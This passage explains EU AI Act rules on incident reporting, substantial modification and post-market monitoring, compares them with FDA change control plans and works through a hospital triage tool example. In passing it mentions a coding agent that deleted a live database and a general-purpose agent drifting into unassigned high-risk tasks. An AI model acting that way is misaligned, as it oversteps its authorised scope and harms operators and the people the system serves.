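The reporting deadline runs from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that monitors less carefully has fewer incidents to report. Article 72 counters this incentive by requiring active monitoring, but only if authorities check the monitoring as well as the reports.

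Makers of medical devices have a narrower reporting duty under Article 73 of the AI Act. If the tool is a medical device and a patient with internal bleeding dies after it ranks them low, its maker reports the death under device law. The AI Act requires a report only for a breach of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination against older patients. This avoids duplicate reports, but the maker may report the death and the discrimination to different authorities even if they have the same cause.

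Some reports go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This applies mainly to companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, with exceptions for products such as medical devices (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), after the Act's deadline of 2 August.

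### When a change makes a different system

If monitoring reveals a problem, the provider will usually want to change the system, and the change may invalidate the original assessment. The EU Act calls a change a substantial modification if it happens after release, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it.

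For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance do not require a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains why and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that can require one.

The recital refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, while the legal definition requires that compliance "is affected". A new operating system might therefore be enough to require a new assessment under the recital, whereas under the definition a company could test the updated system, find no effect and carry on without one. The definition has more legal weight, but a company cannot know whether compliance is affected until it has tested the change.

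A new assessment does not have to repeat every test. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a change does not affect. CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria for which changes require a new assessment, with lists of examples that do and do not. Companies including Microsoft and Apple support or contribute to the project behind the paper and would benefit from fewer reassessments, though predictable rules would also help a three-person hospital team.

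The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get planned changes authorised in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and validate them, and what their effects could be (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA authorises the plan with the original application, so the manufacturer needs no new application for each change in it (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

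A plan for the hospital tool might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain once a year on recent records, with the same inputs and the same five levels |
| Validation | Compare the new version with the original on 20,000 patients that neither saw in training |
| Condition for release | No more missed emergencies than the original, overall or among patients over 75 |
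| Possible effects | Better rankings for older patients could come with worse ones for children, so check both |

Such a plan would help in the example of the ageing patients. The hospital needs a version trained on data from more people over 75. Strict rules about changes can prevent harm, but they can also prolong it, as a long approval process would here by keeping the outdated version in use.

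The EU's exception for foreseen changes works in a similar way. The FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it, but in the EU, a provider that is allowed to do its own conformity assessment also approves its own list of future changes.

Providers also choose how much to include in the initial assessment, which CERRE calls a strategic choice because a broad assessment means fewer reassessments later. But a plan that permits "improvements to the model" would permit almost anything. Even under a precise plan, small losses can add up if the provider compares each version only with the previous one. If the tool recognises 95% of emergencies and each update may lose one percentage point, ten permitted updates could reduce that to 85%. The plan above therefore requires every version to be compared with the original.

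### A supplier's update, a new tool and a new hospital

| Case | Substantial modification in the EU? | Within an FDA change plan? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier silently updates the underlying model | Depends on the effect and on whether the assessment foresaw it | Only if the plan lists such updates and the manufacturer validates each one first |
| An agent gains a tool for ordering blood tests | Probably | Probably not, unless the plan describes that tool |
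| A new hospital uses the same software | Usually not, if it fits the stated purpose | There is no software change to cover |
| The patient mix changes | No | There is no software change to cover |

Suppose the hospital rebuilt its tool on a general-purpose model hosted by a supplier, and the supplier replaced the model overnight with a newer version. CERRE discusses a similar swap in hiring software and concludes that whether a new assessment is needed depends on what the initial one anticipated. The exception for learning systems fits this case poorly, because the old model did not learn anything. An FDA plan could not help with an unannounced update, because the manufacturer has no chance to validate it.

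The first difficulty is noticing that the model has changed. The provider could run the same 500 made-up patients through the tool every night and investigate if unusually many levels change, but it would be better to know about changes in advance. Since the 2026 amendments, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must have a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider needs. The hospital should insist on notice of every new version and the right to keep the old one while it tests the new one.

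That test can be quick. If the team runs 10,000 old records through both versions and the levels differ for 300, a doctor can concentrate on those 300. The comparison would miss errors that both versions make, but the team should already have counted those in the original assessment.

The second case is easier for the law. According to CERRE, a change could affect compliance if, for example, it adds functions that let a system use outside tools and act with more autonomy. The hospital assessed a system that only advised nurses, but a tool that orders blood tests lets the system act on patients. The boundary is less clear if the agent can only read test results, or if a customer switches on a tool that the seller already offers as a setting. Changing a setting within the range that the seller assessed is a foreseen change. A customer who goes beyond that range and makes a substantial modification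 becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

CERRE also describes a case that the rules hardly fit. A company gives a general-purpose agent access to its internal systems, and the agent begins doing work that contributes to a high-risk purpose, such as comparing job candidates, although nobody assigned it that purpose. The Act's rules depend on a person or company having changed the purpose, and here there may be none. Monitoring which tasks the agent performs may be the only way to find out that its risk class should have changed.

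The biggest gap appears when a tool is sold to a new hospital. The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use in the provider's instructions, so selling a tool for adults to a children's hospital would change that purpose, but selling it to another general emergency department would not, even if the patients there are much older. Yet Epic's second sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals. The seller should do a silent run at each new hospital, whether or not the law treats the tool as modified. If the run shows that the tool needs recalibration, an FDA plan could cover that change, provided it explains how the manufacturer will validate the tool at each site.

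A change to one AI system can also affect another. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its system under an approved plan and makes it more accurate. The second system now receives risk scores unlike those in its own tests, and its alarms may get worse. Neither product has had a substantial modification. Under Article 72, providers must analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but the first supplier may not know that the second product exists. Only the hospital knows how the two are connected, so it should list these connections and retest the whole chain after any update.

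### Whether monitoring can replace evidence from before release

Some developers would prefer to release early and correct problems as they appear. There is a reasonable case for this, because tests are artificial and a useful system does no good while it waits for approval. Rao and colleagues agree that tests before release cannot reproduce real use, but conclude that monitoring should complement such tests.

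How far monitoring can replace testing depends on the harm. The damage is roughly the number of cases per day, times the rate of harm, times the days until staff notice and stop it. Suppose a hospital chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day about visiting hours and gets 1% wrong. If staff notice after two days, 40 visitors have had a wrong answer. The hospital can apologise and correct it, so elaborate testing would hardly be worth the cost.

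The triage tool harms 100 patients a year in production, so if the seller takes three months to recognise the problem, 25 patients will have been harmed, some possibly fatally.

| Harm | Frequent? | Visible? | Reversible? | Can monitoring replace earlier evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong visiting hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The triage tool confuses levels 4 and 5 | Yes | Fairly | Usually | Largely |
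| Hiring software favours younger applicants | Yes | Only in group statistics | Rarely | No |
| An agent deletes a live database | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| The triage tool misses internal bleeding | No | Often not | No | No |

Monitoring works as a substitute when a harm is frequent, visible and reversible, and the lack of any one of these can rule it out. Bias in hiring software may affect thousands of people and still be hard to see, because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. When a coding agent deleted a database in nine seconds, the deletion was obvious, but noticing it did not prevent the harm.

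Monitoring also depends on the earlier evidence it would replace. The hospital can't tell whether errors have increased unless it knows how many there were before. It also needs error rates by age from an earlier test to predict how a change in patients' ages will affect errors.

Even good evidence from before release goes out of date, so systems in live use still need monitoring. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to age fastest, since attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards. They expect findings about logging and access controls to last longer, and findings about who may make decisions to last longest. A developer should therefore repeat behavioural tests on a schedule, even when neither the model nor its users seem to have changed.

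Monitoring for rare and irreversible harms is more useful if it includes errors that people caught. When a nurse moves a patient from level 4 to level 1 and the patient needs surgery an hour later, the hospital learns about a dangerous error without anyone dying. If nurses catch half of these errors, recording them doubles the number of cases the team can learn from.
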